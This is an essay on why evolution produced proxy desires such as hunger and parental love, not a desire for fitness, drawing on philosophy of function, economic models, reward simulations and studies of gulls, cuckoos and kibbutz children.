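When we trace a desire's effects to find its content, a sensible place to stop is the effect that distinguishes it from other desires. Hunger contributed to fitness by getting food into frogs, and thirst by getting water into them. If we traced the effects all the way to fitness, every desire in every animal would have the same content, because selection keeps all adaptations for their effects on fitness. We could then no longer use the content of desires to explain why hunger makes a frog snap and fear makes it jump into the pond. If we stop earlier, fitness helps explain why hunger exists, but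 hunger is a desire for food. Someone who accepts this can say that parental love has the function of raising fitness and still deny that parents want fitness.

Under this theory, a signal isn't always about the cue either. If the frog's signal is about food and not dark spots, then a sweet taste is likewise about nourishment and not sweetness, and an artificial sweetener produces a false signal. Yet a person who orders a diet cola because it has no calories gets what she wants. We can avoid the contradiction by treating these as two states, a false signal on the tongue and a considered desire that is satisfied. But no ancestor ever wanted a diet cola, so it is unclear how evolutionary history could have given that desire its content.

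Millikan's answer is that a thing can get its function from whatever produced it. Selection gave the chameleon a mechanism for matching its skin to its background. If a chameleon sits on a background that no chameleon has ever sat on, its colour is new but still has the function of matching that background. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that such functions solve the problem of novel contents and that every theory of function based on selection needs them. In the same way, a mechanism for attaching parents to infants could give a mother's love for a particular baby the function of protecting that baby.

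That works well unless the baby is adopted. If the mechanism's function is to attach parents to infants in their care, it is working correctly when an adoptive mother loves her child. If its function is to attach parents to their own offspring, her love is the same kind of error as the frog's snap at the pellet. Both descriptions fit the mechanism's evolutionary history, because infants in a mother's care were usually her own. But the second is hard to accept as an account of what she wants, because she knows that the child is adopted and isn't mistaken about anything.

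### The organism as agent and selection as agent

Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two ways of thinking about biology in terms of agents. The first treats an evolved organism as the agent, behaving as if it were trying to survive, reproduce or maximise its inclusive fitness, as in "wasps try to have the right number of sons". The second treats natural selection, or "Mother Nature", as an agent that compares variants and picks the fittest, as in "evolution wanted us to have children". A writer who confuses the two can easily conclude that because selection "chose" our ancestors for their fitness, fitness must be our goal.

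Okasha is more sympathetic to the first habit, provided the organism has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its evolved traits work together towards one overall goal. They usually do, but there are exceptions. A male house mouse with one copy of the *t* haplotype, a group of genes inherited together, passes it on to far more than half his offspring. Mice with two copies die young or, if male, are sterile, so what benefits the haplotype harms the other genes in the same mouse. If such conflicts were common within a mouse, it would make little sense to ask what the mouse as a whole was trying to achieve. Where they are rare, we can treat the mouse as an agent, and which quantity it appears to maximise then depends on the contested conditions for maximising inclusive fitness.

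Treating selection as the agent is harder to defend, because selection has no foresight. As Dennett puts it, selection "can only filter", so it keeps a useful variant if one turns up but cannot search for one. Dennett doesn't think this rules out the language of purposes, because some human engineers are also unimaginative and adopt whatever solution occurs to them. But even an unimaginative engineer has beliefs about what will work. von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, argues that attributing beliefs to Mother Nature adds nothing to our predictions. A mother who wrongly believes that the medicine is in the kitchen will look for it there, so we need to know both her belief and her desire to predict where she goes. With selection, all that matters is which variants actually do better. Talk of agents is useful largely because it lets us combine a desire with a belief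 that may be false.

### Two definitions from alignment research

Alignment researchers have needed definitions of "optimiser" that could apply to both computer programs and animals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities, such as actions or plans, for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Under this definition, a bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. A plant isn't one either, because it only follows rules that selection has tuned. A person choosing between two schools for a child is usually an optimiser.

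Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system by its behaviour, regardless of what is inside it. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A ball in a bowl qualifies because it rolls back to the bottom after a push, but a satellite doesn't, because a push leaves it in a different orbit. The system includes everything involved, so the room, boiler and thermostat together form one system that tends towards 20 degrees.

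Flint's definition suggests a test of whether a family tends towards fitness or something else. If a parent loses a job or a child falls ill, the family usually returns to a state in which the child is fed and healthy. If a hospital sends two couples home with each other's babies and nobody notices, raising the child no longer adds to either couple's fitness. Both couples will still steer towards a healthy child as persistently as they would have with their own. The target states are therefore ones in which the child at home is doing well, whether or not the parents have any descendants.

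In Flint's sense, selection sometimes has a target, which is a set of traits and need not be the set with the highest average fitness. In Hamilton's model with two wasp mothers on each patch, selection would reverse any accidental rise in the share of sons, so the population is an optimising system whose target is one quarter sons, even though the wasps would do better on average with fewer sons. By contrast, the toxin-making bacteria go round in a cycle and never settle in one state.

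| Account | Natural selection | Thermostat | Human parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Has a goal to the extent that treating it as an agent helps to predict what evolves; the goal is then fitness | Has a very thin one, a set temperature | Has one, the child's wellbeing |
| Millikan | Has none, because no earlier process selected it to do anything | Has the purpose its makers gave it, a set temperature | Has one, the child's wellbeing; fitness explains why the desire exists |
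| Okasha | Has one only in a figurative sense, and the figure often misleads | Is not an evolved agent, and has no set of traits to unify | Behaves, at best, as if she had one, fitness; what she wants is a separate matter |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Counts as an optimiser for fitness in their paper, but nothing in it represents fitness explicitly | Has none, because it doesn't search | Has one when she plans, usually the child's wellbeing |
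| Flint | Sometimes has one, a stable set of traits | Has one together with the room and boiler, a temperature range | Has one together with her surroundings, a thriving child at home |

Dennett, Okasha and Flint all allow some kind of goal that nothing in the creature represents, but this gives less support than one might expect to the idea that people pursue fitness. Only Okasha's account gives a parent the goal of fitness, and it uses "goal" to describe how her evolved traits fit together, not what she is after. On the other accounts, her goal is the child, rather than fitness or a cue such as crying. If she heard a recording of crying from an empty cot, she would go and look for the baby.

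### Where the accounts still disagree

Hubinger and colleagues would say that a thermostat has no goal, and Flint would say that a heated room has one. They could agree on every fact about the room, including that nothing in it searches through options and that it returns to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, so no discovery about thermostats could show either of them to be wrong. They use the word "optimise" for different purposes. Hubinger and colleagues want to pick out systems whose inner objective might differ from the one they were trained on, and Flint wants a concept that doesn't require dividing the world into an agent and its surroundings. Millikan's view of biological function also applies to "goal". She calls it "quite pointless" to argue over the one correct concept, but thinks it important to ask how useful each concept is and how they relate.

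Whether selection optimises for fitness is largely a question about words, and so is some of the dispute between biologists who say that organisms maximise fitness and critics who reply that nobody wants it. The biologists usually mean that organisms behave as if they were pursuing fitness, while the critics are talking about what organisms intend. We can check whether a biologist and a critic really disagree by asking both what a particular person would do in unfamiliar circumstances. If they make the same prediction, they disagree only about wording. If the biologist expects a rich man to look for ways to father more children and the critic expects him to buy a boat, they disagree about behaviour, and they can test their predictions by observing rich men.

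Dennett and Millikan's disagreement is not only about wording. Dennett holds that when two interpretations of a creature work equally well, there is no fact about which is right, so there may be no answer to whether the frog wanted a fly, food or a dark spot. Millikan holds that the frog's history can determine the answer even if biologists never find it out. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, assembling an exact copy of a living person. Suppose the person is a mother, and the copy hurries to her child when it cries. By Dennett's test the copy wants to comfort the child, and by Hubinger and colleagues' and Flint's definitions it is optimising for whatever the mother was. Millikan's view implies that the copy wants nothing, because nothing in it has a history of selection.

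That is hard to believe of someone who is holding a crying child and looking for its blanket. Defenders of the historical view reply that they are explaining what desires are in the real world, where nothing so complicated appears by accident, and that their account needn't match our intuitions about freak cases. That is reasonable, but the case still suggests that evolution could cause what parents want without being part of what makes it a want. Even on Millikan's view, the mother that the lightning copied wanted the child to be comfortable, rather than wanting to raise her own fitness.

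Other disagreements are empirical. How far an organism has unity of purpose depends on how many genes behave like the *t* haplotype and how well the rest of the genome suppresses them. Another open question is whether a brain represents fitness, which it could do without the creature knowing Hamilton's theory. The brain would need an internal state that rose and fell with an action's expected effect on inclusive fitness and that guided the creature's choices. Such a state would count as representing fitness for Hubinger and colleagues, and probably for Millikan too. The mechanisms described in earlier sections are much more piecemeal. One responds to sugar, for example, and another to the people one grew up with. To tell the two kinds of brain apart, a researcher would have to change how much an action helped the creature's relatives and let the creature find this out, while keeping the usual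 cues the same. The researcher could then see whether the creature's choices changed.

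## Why selection builds proxies instead of a desire for fitness

A brain could in principle estimate how each action would affect inclusive fitness and choose the action with the highest estimate. A creature with such a brain would stop wanting sugar once sugar no longer increased its fitness. Biologists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several reasons why selection produced hunger, lust and parental love instead. Most of these explain quite well why a creature needs such motives, but it is harder to explain why it doesn't also have a strong desire for descendants.

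### The missing concept

Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that no brain represented natural selection until less than two centuries ago. Inclusive fitness is a newer and more abstract idea. Selection could hardly have produced a desire for something nobody had a concept of. The concept alone would also have been of little use, because someone who tried to maximise inclusive fitness without knowing what raises it would do badly. Biologists worked out much of that only in the last century, including how returning favours can raise fitness.

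Yudkowsky thinks a creature could in principle be born with the concept of fitness and a stock of facts about what serves it. It would eat because it knew that starving animals don't reproduce, and explore because it knew that exploring tends to be useful, so it would need neither hunger nor curiosity. He explains the absence of such creatures by the order in which abilities evolved. For millions of years before any animal could reason about distant consequences, brains learned from rewards that were correlated with reproduction, such as the taste of fat. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already liked. A software engineer could have rewritten the old rewards as facts about fitness and given the new planner fitness as its only goal, but selection can't redesign a whole system at once. This is also why the human retina is built back to front.

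This is a good explanation of why hunger survived the arrival of reasoning, but selection could have added a wish for descendants without removing hunger. Such a wish needn't refer to fitness, since our ancestors could certainly think about grandchildren. "Have many grandchildren who survive" is a much better guide to inclusive fitness than sweetness or sex, and someone who cared about little else would probably leave more descendants than most of us do. Yet it isn't most people's dominant motive. Many people want grandchildren, but someone delighted by the thought of three may be appalled by the thought of a hundred, and on an ordinary afternoon the wish to read a book has more influence on what they do.

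Being able to think of a goal is not enough for selection to strengthen a desire for it. For selection to strengthen a desire for grandchildren, some people must already have planned for grandchildren, and their plans must have worked better than what their neighbours were doing. Genetic differences must also have affected how strongly people felt the desire. Any of these conditions could have failed. Such plans take decades to carry out, so they may not have worked better. Genes influence motives only through the long process of brain development, so there may have been no variant that strengthened this desire without disturbing others. Nobody evolved to want inclusive fitness as such because our ancestors lacked the concept, but that does not explain why similar desires, such as the desire for grandchildren, are weak.

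### Too few offspring to learn from

Tooby and Cosmides argue that an animal can't observe its fitness in time to learn from it. It can taste the sugar in a berry within seconds, but to find out whether eating the berry raised its fitness, it would have to compare its descendants with those it would otherwise have had, many of whom would be born after its death. The relation between an act and fitness appears only as a statistical pattern across many lives. To learn from results whether to avoid her brother as a mate, a woman would need to have children with him and with an unrelated man, then compare the children. An inherited sexual aversion to people she grew up with lets her avoid him without making that comparison.

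The economist Arthur Robson turned this argument into a formal model. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, asks why animals have utility functions, which are scales of value that guide their choices, rather than inherited fixed instructions. One advantage is that an animal needs fewer values than instructions. If 100 foods turn up in pairs, it needs 4,950 instructions to cover every choice, but only 100 values. A scale of value also helps in situations that no ancestor met. In Robson's model, an animal chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown odds, such as two places to forage. Each choice gives it some rate of consumption, which determines how fast it can expect to produce offspring. If it values consumption by the average number of offspring that results, a simple rule of thumb gives it the most expected offspring. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature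 Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, adds the converse, that any rule that does best whatever the odds must choose as if it contained this same utility function.

The animal in the model values consumption, although it could have waited to see how many offspring each option produced. Robson's answer is that one lifetime produces too few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B has these odds reversed. On average A yields 5/3 offspring and B yields 4/3. An animal that doesn't know this tries each option once and commits to whichever produced more, choosing at random after a tie. A wins outright with probability 4/9, and a tie also has probability 4/9, so the animal commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. Its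 average is then

(2/3 × 5/3) + (1/3 × 4/3) = 14/9, or about 1.56 offspring.

An animal born with a preference for A averages 5/3, or about 1.67. If the two types reproduce asexually and start out equally common, this small difference is enough for those born preferring A to outnumber the others by about two to one after ten generations.

An inborn preference for A helps only if A is always better. Suppose A and B are two valleys, and the better one varies by region. Selection can no longer build in a preference for either valley, but it can build in a taste for food. Suppose also that the better valley provides food on two days in three and the worse valley on one day in three, with the same average numbers of offspring as before. An animal that spends 30 days in each valley and then settles where it ate more often will choose the worse valley less than one time in a hundred, so it averages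 almost 1.67 offspring. An animal that judges the valleys by raising one litter in each still averages 1.56. Even if it raised three litters in each, it would choose the worse valley about one time in five, and by then much of its life would be over.

Offspring are therefore a poor reward for an animal that learns by trial and error. But people can also want and plan for something without having learned from past results. A couple who have never had a child can want one and move to a larger house to prepare. Planning for descendants still doesn't make other desires unnecessary, because planners make mistakes.

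### Tastes that make up for bad beliefs

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, imagine a creature that wants to succeed at surviving and reproducing. It makes one decision, which is whether to accept an option such as eating a piece of food. It will succeed with probability *p* if it eats and *q* if it doesn't. It has to estimate both from noisy signals, and it interprets every signal by the same rule, although some signals are more trustworthy than others. Success is worth 1 to the creature, and the act of eating gives it some further satisfaction *y*, whatever happens afterwards. It eats when

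*y* + estimate of *p* > estimate of *q*

If the creature understands the world correctly, the best value of *y* is zero, because a liking for food would only distort its choices. If it makes systematic mistakes, the best *y* makes it undecided in exactly those situations where eating and not eating are equally good on average.

In one of their examples, *p* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the creature knows it exactly. *q* is always 1/3, but the creature's signal about *q* carries no information and may suggest any number between 0 and 1. On average the creature thinks its chance of success without eating is 1/2, so it underestimates the risk of not eating. The best *y* is 1/3.

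| Creature | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Wants only success, and misjudges *q* | 0.500 |
| Misjudges *q*, but also likes eating (*y* = 1/3) | 0.525 |
| Wants only success, and knows that *q* is 1/3 | 0.556 |

The taste for food recovers a little under half of what the creature loses through ignorance.

The strength of a taste therefore depends on how badly the creature misjudges an action when it is close to undecided, and need not reflect how much the action contributes to fitness. People who like sex and know that courtship leads to it don't need to enjoy courtship for its own sake. But where beliefs are almost useless as a guide, the urge should be nearly irresistible. People can choose not to blink, for example, but only for a few seconds, and they are unlikely ever to have reliable information that a longer pause would be a good idea.

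The argument assumes that selection can adjust tastes more easily than beliefs. Samuelson and Swinkels defend this with the example of carrots. A genetic variant that makes carrots slightly tastier can spread if carrot-eaters do well, however complicated the reason. To build in the reason, selection would have to produce a brain that knew about vitamin A, its effects on the body and their effects on reproduction. They estimate that describing basic grammar, of which humans seem to have some inborn knowledge, would take a couple of dozen pages, while describing even our present rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would take thousands.

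That argument is convincing for nutrition, but some useful beliefs are much simpler. In the example above, an inborn pessimism about going hungry that took 1/3 off every estimate of *q* would produce the same choices as the taste for food. But the creature could unlearn the pessimism with experience, while the taste would remain. Samuelson and Swinkels's remarks about famine suggest why unlearning the pessimism might be dangerous. Even after many generations of plenty, the next year may bring a famine, and a creature that trusted its own experience would stop preparing for one.

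Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, put inherited and personal information into one formula. Imagine an animal deciding how much fat to store for the winter, which loses offspring in proportion to the square of its error. The experience of its ancestors points to 10 units, and its own observations this autumn point to 16. If these are equally reliable, it should store 13. An animal that wants only offspring, and knows nothing of its ancestors' experience, will store 16. Selection can correct this by giving it a liking for amounts near 10. In simplified notation, its utility becomes

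offspring − [λ / (1 − λ)] × (amount stored − 10)²

where λ is the reliability of the inherited information as a share of the total. With λ = 1/2, the animal stores 13. With λ = 0.9, the liking counts nine times as heavily and the animal stores 10.6. Rayo and Robson prove, for a broad class of such decisions, that wanting offspring alone is almost never best for an animal that lacks the inherited information.

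They illustrate the idea with a hiker crossing Baffin Island, who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although the many river crossings are more dangerous in total. The hiker almost never has a good reason to approach a polar bear, so it is safe to rely on an inborn fear. But the hiker often has good reasons to cross a river, and has to judge the local conditions each time.

Neither model explains why a desire for offspring should be weak or absent. Samuelson and Swinkels's creature still wants success, and Rayo and Robson's utility function still includes offspring. Rayo and Robson note that one could rewrite the function without mentioning offspring, since their number depends on the action and the circumstances, but the animal would make the same choices. Both models therefore allow for a parent who enjoys food for its own sake and also wants as many descendants as possible.

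### Wanting the child to do well

A similar question is whether we should expect selection to produce parents who want their children to do well, or parents who want only their own pleasure and believe that thriving children will bring it. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson compared the two designs by how reliably each would make parents help their children, whether the variation needed to produce it was available, and how much energy it would use.

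They think the direct desire is more reliable. When a child falls ill, a parent who cares about the child has to notice the illness and act. A parent who cares only about pleasure must also expect that the illness will make her miserable and that helping will bring relief. If both parents notice 95 per cent of illnesses, and this further step works 90 per cent of the time, the pleasure-seeker helps in only about 86 per cent of cases. A parent with both motives would be more reliable still, because either motive could make up for a failure of the other. The direct desire was probably no less available, since the pleasure-seeker also has to keep track of how the child is doing, and there is no obvious reason why it would use more energy.

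One reply is that selection could have made the pleasure-seeking parent's extra step almost infallible. If a child's crying distresses her at once, and she can't help believing that comforting the child will end the distress, she will be nearly as reliable as a parent who loves the child directly. The original argument still gives some reason to expect direct parental love, but how much depends on how often the connection between helping the child and pleasure would have failed.

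By the same reasoning, a desire for fitness would have one advantage over parental love. Children can thrive without adding to a parent's fitness, as when they are adopted, so wanting fitness directly would remove one more connection that could fail. But to act on that desire, a parent would have to know how her fitness was doing. She can see that a child has a fever, but not how much the fever has changed her inclusive fitness. A parent can observe her child's wellbeing, which is close enough to fitness to have been a good proxy for it.

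### A scale of satisfaction that moves

Proxies also seldom leave us satisfied for long when we get more of what we want. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, explain this by treating happiness as an instrument for ranking possible actions. The instrument is limited because satisfaction can't rise or fall without bound, and because people make mistakes when two options would satisfy them almost equally (Robson and Samuelson, 2011). Collins, in *The evolution of happiness*, compares the problem to setting the range of a voltmeter, whose needle barely moves if the range is too high and jumps to the maximum if it is too low.

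Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 100 points, and a person can't distinguish options less than one point apart. If the scale has to cover diets from 0 to 10,000 calories a day, each point stands for 100 calories, and she can't tell which of two diets has 60 calories more. If it covers only 1,500 to 2,500 calories, each point stands for 10 calories, and she can tell easily. But the narrower scale has to shift when her circumstances change.

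Rayo and Becker find that evolution favours a scale that measures success against a reference point, which changes to match what the person could achieve. Comparing oneself with one's past or one's neighbours is a special case. Happiness then keeps returning to its long-term average. In a model by Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022), people with a limited ability to make fine distinctions keep adjusting their scale, and they too get used to improvements and come to prefer rising consumption.

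If this is right, people's satisfaction is a poor measure of how well they are doing by any fixed standard, including fitness. A woman whose family becomes permanently better fed may soon be no happier than before. But the model doesn't explain why satisfaction depends on food and status, since a brain that measured fitness directly on a limited scale would also have to keep adjusting that scale.

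### Simulated creatures with different rewards

Computer simulations can make fitness easy to observe, which lets researchers test whether a proxy still helps. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated a creature in a 36-square grid divided by walls into four connected rooms. Food stayed in one corner and water in another throughout each lifetime, but the corners varied between lifetimes. Each time the creature ate, it gained one point of fitness and stopped being hungry for one step. Drinking added no fitness, but the creature couldn't eat while it was thirsty, and after a drink it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

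Over 75,000 steps, the creature learned by trial and error to pursue an internal reward that depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 versions of this reward and recorded how much fitness each produced. The best version is shown below.

| State | Fitness gained per step | Best internal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
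| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, but thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Rewarding only eating did very poorly. Adding a penalty for hunger helped, but many rewards that also took account of thirst did better still, and all of these gave a hungry creature less reward when it was also thirsty. The size of the thirst penalty mattered, because some versions made relief from thirst so attractive that the creatures spent far more time free of thirst but gained less fitness.

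The penalty probably helps because it makes drinking worthwhile immediately. Without it, a creature that drinks gets no benefit until it has also found food and eaten, so it is slow to connect drinking with the benefit. With unlimited experience, the learning method would in principle find the best way to eat even if the reward ignored thirst. The proxy helps because a lifetime is short, even though fitness in this world is as easy to observe as a meal.

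Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to creatures that learn a model of their surroundings, and to surroundings where current observations aren't enough to predict what comes next. They were particularly interested in activities that seem rewarding in themselves. Hungry rats, for example, will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between such rewards and food, because rewarding behaviours vary in how directly they are connected to evolutionary success. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, studied how to design rewards for agents with limited abilities.

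In the 2009 experiment, the researchers checked every reward on a list, so the result doesn't show whether selection would have found the best one. David Ackley and Michael Littman let rewards evolve in a simulation published in 1991. Each creature inherited one network that rated situations as good or bad, and another that learned how to act from those ratings. Creatures that inherited misleading ratings became better at harming themselves, for instance by running towards predators, and selection gradually replaced them with creatures that had learned to approach food and avoid danger.

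### The cost of working out fitness

Another explanation is that brains have limited computing power. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell argues that a brain running on 20 watts can achieve the highest expected inclusive fitness only by pursuing a proxy. He thinks a mind that tried to reason from each action to its effect on fitness would fail miserably. Robson makes a related comparison with Deep Blue, which needed scores for positions because it could examine every combination of moves only a short way ahead. A programmer could estimate those scores from the results of many complete games, much as a taste for fat reflects the results of many complete lives.

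Computing power may not have been the main obstacle. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a human about 86 billion, which may be plenty for fairly general kinds of problem-solving. But animals lack information that no amount of thought can supply, such as whether a baby will grow up to have children. A desire for fitness also wouldn't require a calculation at every meal, just as someone saving for retirement can follow a budget and review it once a year instead of recalculating her pension whenever she buys lunch. Limited computation explains why a creature needs shortcuts, but those shortcuts could have been beliefs about how to raise fitness, which the creature could revise when they stopped working.

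Desires may have worked better than revisable beliefs partly because it is harder to talk people out of a desire. Suppose a young man wanted only inclusive fitness and relied on argument to decide how to achieve it. His elder brother could tell him that the best way was to stay unmarried and help raise his nephews. The advice might be correct, but the young man could not check it, and his brother would gain from it either way. A man who wants a wife and children for their own sake is harder to exploit. This is speculative, though it fits Samuelson and Swinkels's account, in which strong urges are most useful where beliefs are least reliable.

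### When a desire for fitness would do better

Samuelson and Swinkels show that if a creature fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world, wanting only to maximise its expected number of descendants would do better than any mixture of that desire with tastes for food or sex. Rayo and Robson reach the same result for an animal that knows everything its ancestors' experience could have told it. In their formula, the inherited liking also disappears when inherited information adds nothing to the animal's own. Robson's argument about small samples would weaken for an animal that could see the results of a great many births, and the thirst penalty would matter less to a creature that had far more time to learn.

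Our ancestors met none of these conditions. People today come closer, because they can look up what is known about nutrition, fertility and inherited disease, and their surroundings have changed so much that inherited tastes are a worse guide. Rayo and Robson accept that the mechanism they describe may no longer be the best for fitness, particularly now that people have contraception. That is no reason to expect people to desire fitness already, because selection would need many generations to strengthen such a desire. Yudkowsky guesses that a billion more years of natural selection might produce one.

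Even then, these models favour only a desire for offspring. They leave out the effects of an individual's behaviour on its relatives, so a creature perfectly designed by their standard might ignore its sister's children. For a desire for inclusive fitness to do better, the creature would also have to know how many more children its sister would raise with its help.

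## What animals and people do when a cue and fitness come apart

An organism that wants fitness and one that follows old cues to fitness behave alike until conditions change. To tell them apart, researchers look for situations where the cue is still present but no longer brings a fitness benefit, and see whether the organism keeps responding to the cue.

A creature that keeps following a misleading cue may still desire fitness and simply be badly informed. A doctor who unknowingly prescribes counterfeit pills still wants her patients to recover. Some mistakes are also worth risking. Suppose a male insect sees an object that has a one-in-ten chance of being a female. He would gain 1 unit of fitness from mating and lose 0.02 from a wasted attempt. His expected gain from trying is 0.1 and his expected loss is 0.018, so a perfect fitness maximiser would try too, and would be wrong nine times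 in ten. The most informative cases are therefore those in which the creature could discover its mistake and do something better. Even then, changing course doesn't prove a desire for fitness, since the creature may only have switched to a more reliable cue.

### Exaggerated stimuli and ecological traps

Gull chicks beg by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill, which prompts the parent to bring up food. In *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication*, researchers played recorded parental calls to one-day-old chicks, then nodded a model gull's head at them to make them beg. Around 1950, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model head. Biologists call a cue that works better than the natural one a *supernormal stimulus*. The rod provides no food, but a newly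 hatched chick can't know that, so the experiment doesn't settle what the chick wants, only what triggers its pecking.

Selection can leave an animal with a preference for something more extreme than anything it normally meets, and *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* suggests how. The researchers offered printed replicas of snail shells to a fish that shelters in empty ones. The most common pattern was a preference for the most exaggerated replicas, whose features were three standard deviations above the average. Such shells could occur in nature but would be rare. A fish may often benefit from preferring slightly exaggerated shells but seldom meet one that is too exaggerated, so selection does little to set an upper limit on the preference.

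Male Australian jewel beetles had more opportunity to discover their mistake. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, describe males trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose colour and shiny bumps resemble a female's wing cases. WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) recounts that when Gwynne and Rentz put some bottles out, two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour. They saw six males mount bottles, and all six stayed until the biologists removed them. One stayed while ants bit his genitals. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Gwynne explains that an occasional mating error does a male little harm because sperm takes little energy to produce. That explains why a male would approach a bottle, much as in the calculation above, but not why he would stay. Each minute without success should make it less likely that the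 object is a female, and Rentz remembers finding pieces of many dead beetles around the more attractive bottles.

An *ecological trap* is a habitat that animals prefer even though they do worse there than in other available habitats. It usually arises when people change the surroundings so that an old cue no longer indicates a good place to live or breed. Mayflies, for example, have to lay their eggs in water, which they find by the way its surface polarises light. György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics showed in 1998 that dry asphalt polarises light in a similar way, and that mayflies lay their eggs on roads, where the eggs die. This mistake does far more damage to fitness than a male beetle's, because a female can lose all her offspring at once. But an adult mayfly lives too briefly to learn from the result, and as far as we know her ancestors never met anything else that looked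 so much like water.

### Cuckoos and the birds that feed them

The reed warbler is a small songbird that often raises common cuckoo chicks. Once a cuckoo chick has pushed out the warblers' own eggs or young, the parents bring it as much food as they would bring a whole brood. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos exploit hosts with begging calls that mimic a brood*, put a single blackbird or song thrush chick as big as a cuckoo chick in a warbler's nest. The parents brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo, so size alone doesn't explain the feeding. When a loudspeaker beside the chick played the calls of a cuckoo chick, or of several reed warbler chicks, the parents brought as much as they would for a cuckoo.

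The same three biologists explained in 1999 how host parents decide how much food to bring. The parents respond to both the open mouths they see and the calls they hear, which together indicate hunger more accurately than either does alone. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth to show, so it makes up for the missing ones by calling more. Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, says the cuckoo exploits its host's sensory predispositions.

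An exaggerated signal doesn't always make hosts bring more food. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo is not a supernormal stimulus*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) reddened the mouths of nestlings in the nests of robins, dunnocks and reed warblers. The parents gave these nestlings no more food than the others, although many people had supposed that hosts couldn't resist a cuckoo chick's bright red mouth. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, researchers played cuckoo calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. The swallows did not bring more food, and males brought less. Reed warblers therefore seem to follow a fairly good rule for feeding their own young, and the cuckoo chick supplies the cues that trigger it.

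The warblers' behaviour is only moderate evidence about what they want, because a bird that wanted surviving offspring and believed the cuckoo was hers would also feed it. The way hosts' defences have evolved is stronger evidence. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes experiments supporting the view that hosts evolved to reject strange eggs and attack adult cuckoos because cuckoos used their nests. Rejecting eggs is risky, since a bird may damage or throw out its own. Some hosts may accept cuckoo eggs because a better defence hasn't had time to evolve, and others because the defence would do them more harm than good.

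Many hosts learn what their own eggs look like and reject eggs that differ. This corrects one error, but the learned appearance is still only a proxy for whether an egg is their own. In 1993 the biologist Arnon Lotem argued that learning to recognise chicks in the same way could do a host more harm than good. If a cuckoo took over a warbler's first nest, the only chick she saw would be a cuckoo, and she would reject her own chicks in every later year. Learning is safer with eggs, because she usually sees the cuckoo's egg among several of her own. This would explain why a bird that throws out a slightly odd egg will feed an enormous chick of the wrong species. A warbler that understood what cuckoos do, and wanted descendants, could reject the cuckoo chick and still raise her own chicks in later years.

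### People reared together

Unlike a warbler with a chick that isn't hers, people can be told that a cue is misleading. Tooby and Cosmides gave the example of being reared together, which seems to reduce sexual interest even between people who know they are unrelated. The Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck had proposed in 1891 that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other.

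The anthropologist Joseph Shepher looked for the effect in Israeli kibbutzim, which were collective farms. Children there lived from birth in a communal house with others of about the same age and saw their parents for a few hours each afternoon. Shepher examined 2,769 marriages from 211 kibbutzim and estimated that about 4 per cent would fall within peer groups by chance, which would be around 110. His 1971 abstract, given in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*, reports no such marriages. *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009) reports 14, none between people who had been together throughout their first six years.

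Marriage records are an indirect measure of attraction, so this is weaker support for Westermarck than it looks. Most kibbutz children did army service and met other potential partners before they married. John Hartung reanalysed Shepher's data in 1985 and found about as many marriages within groups as one would expect, given the other partners available. Shepher also claimed that parents would have liked their children to marry within the group. According to Shor and Simchai, his only evidence was one parent's joke, and several earlier researchers had described strong disapproval of sex between peers.

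Shor and Simchai interviewed 28 women and 32 men from 22 kibbutzim who had spent at least their first six years in such groups. More than half described strong or moderate attraction to at least one peer, and hardly anyone described aversion. This contradicts the idea that growing up together extinguishes desire, but it doesn't rule out a weaker effect. The interviewees had about six peers of the opposite sex on average, and the interviews didn't measure whether they found those peers less attractive than other people they knew. They may also have misremembered, or said what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear.

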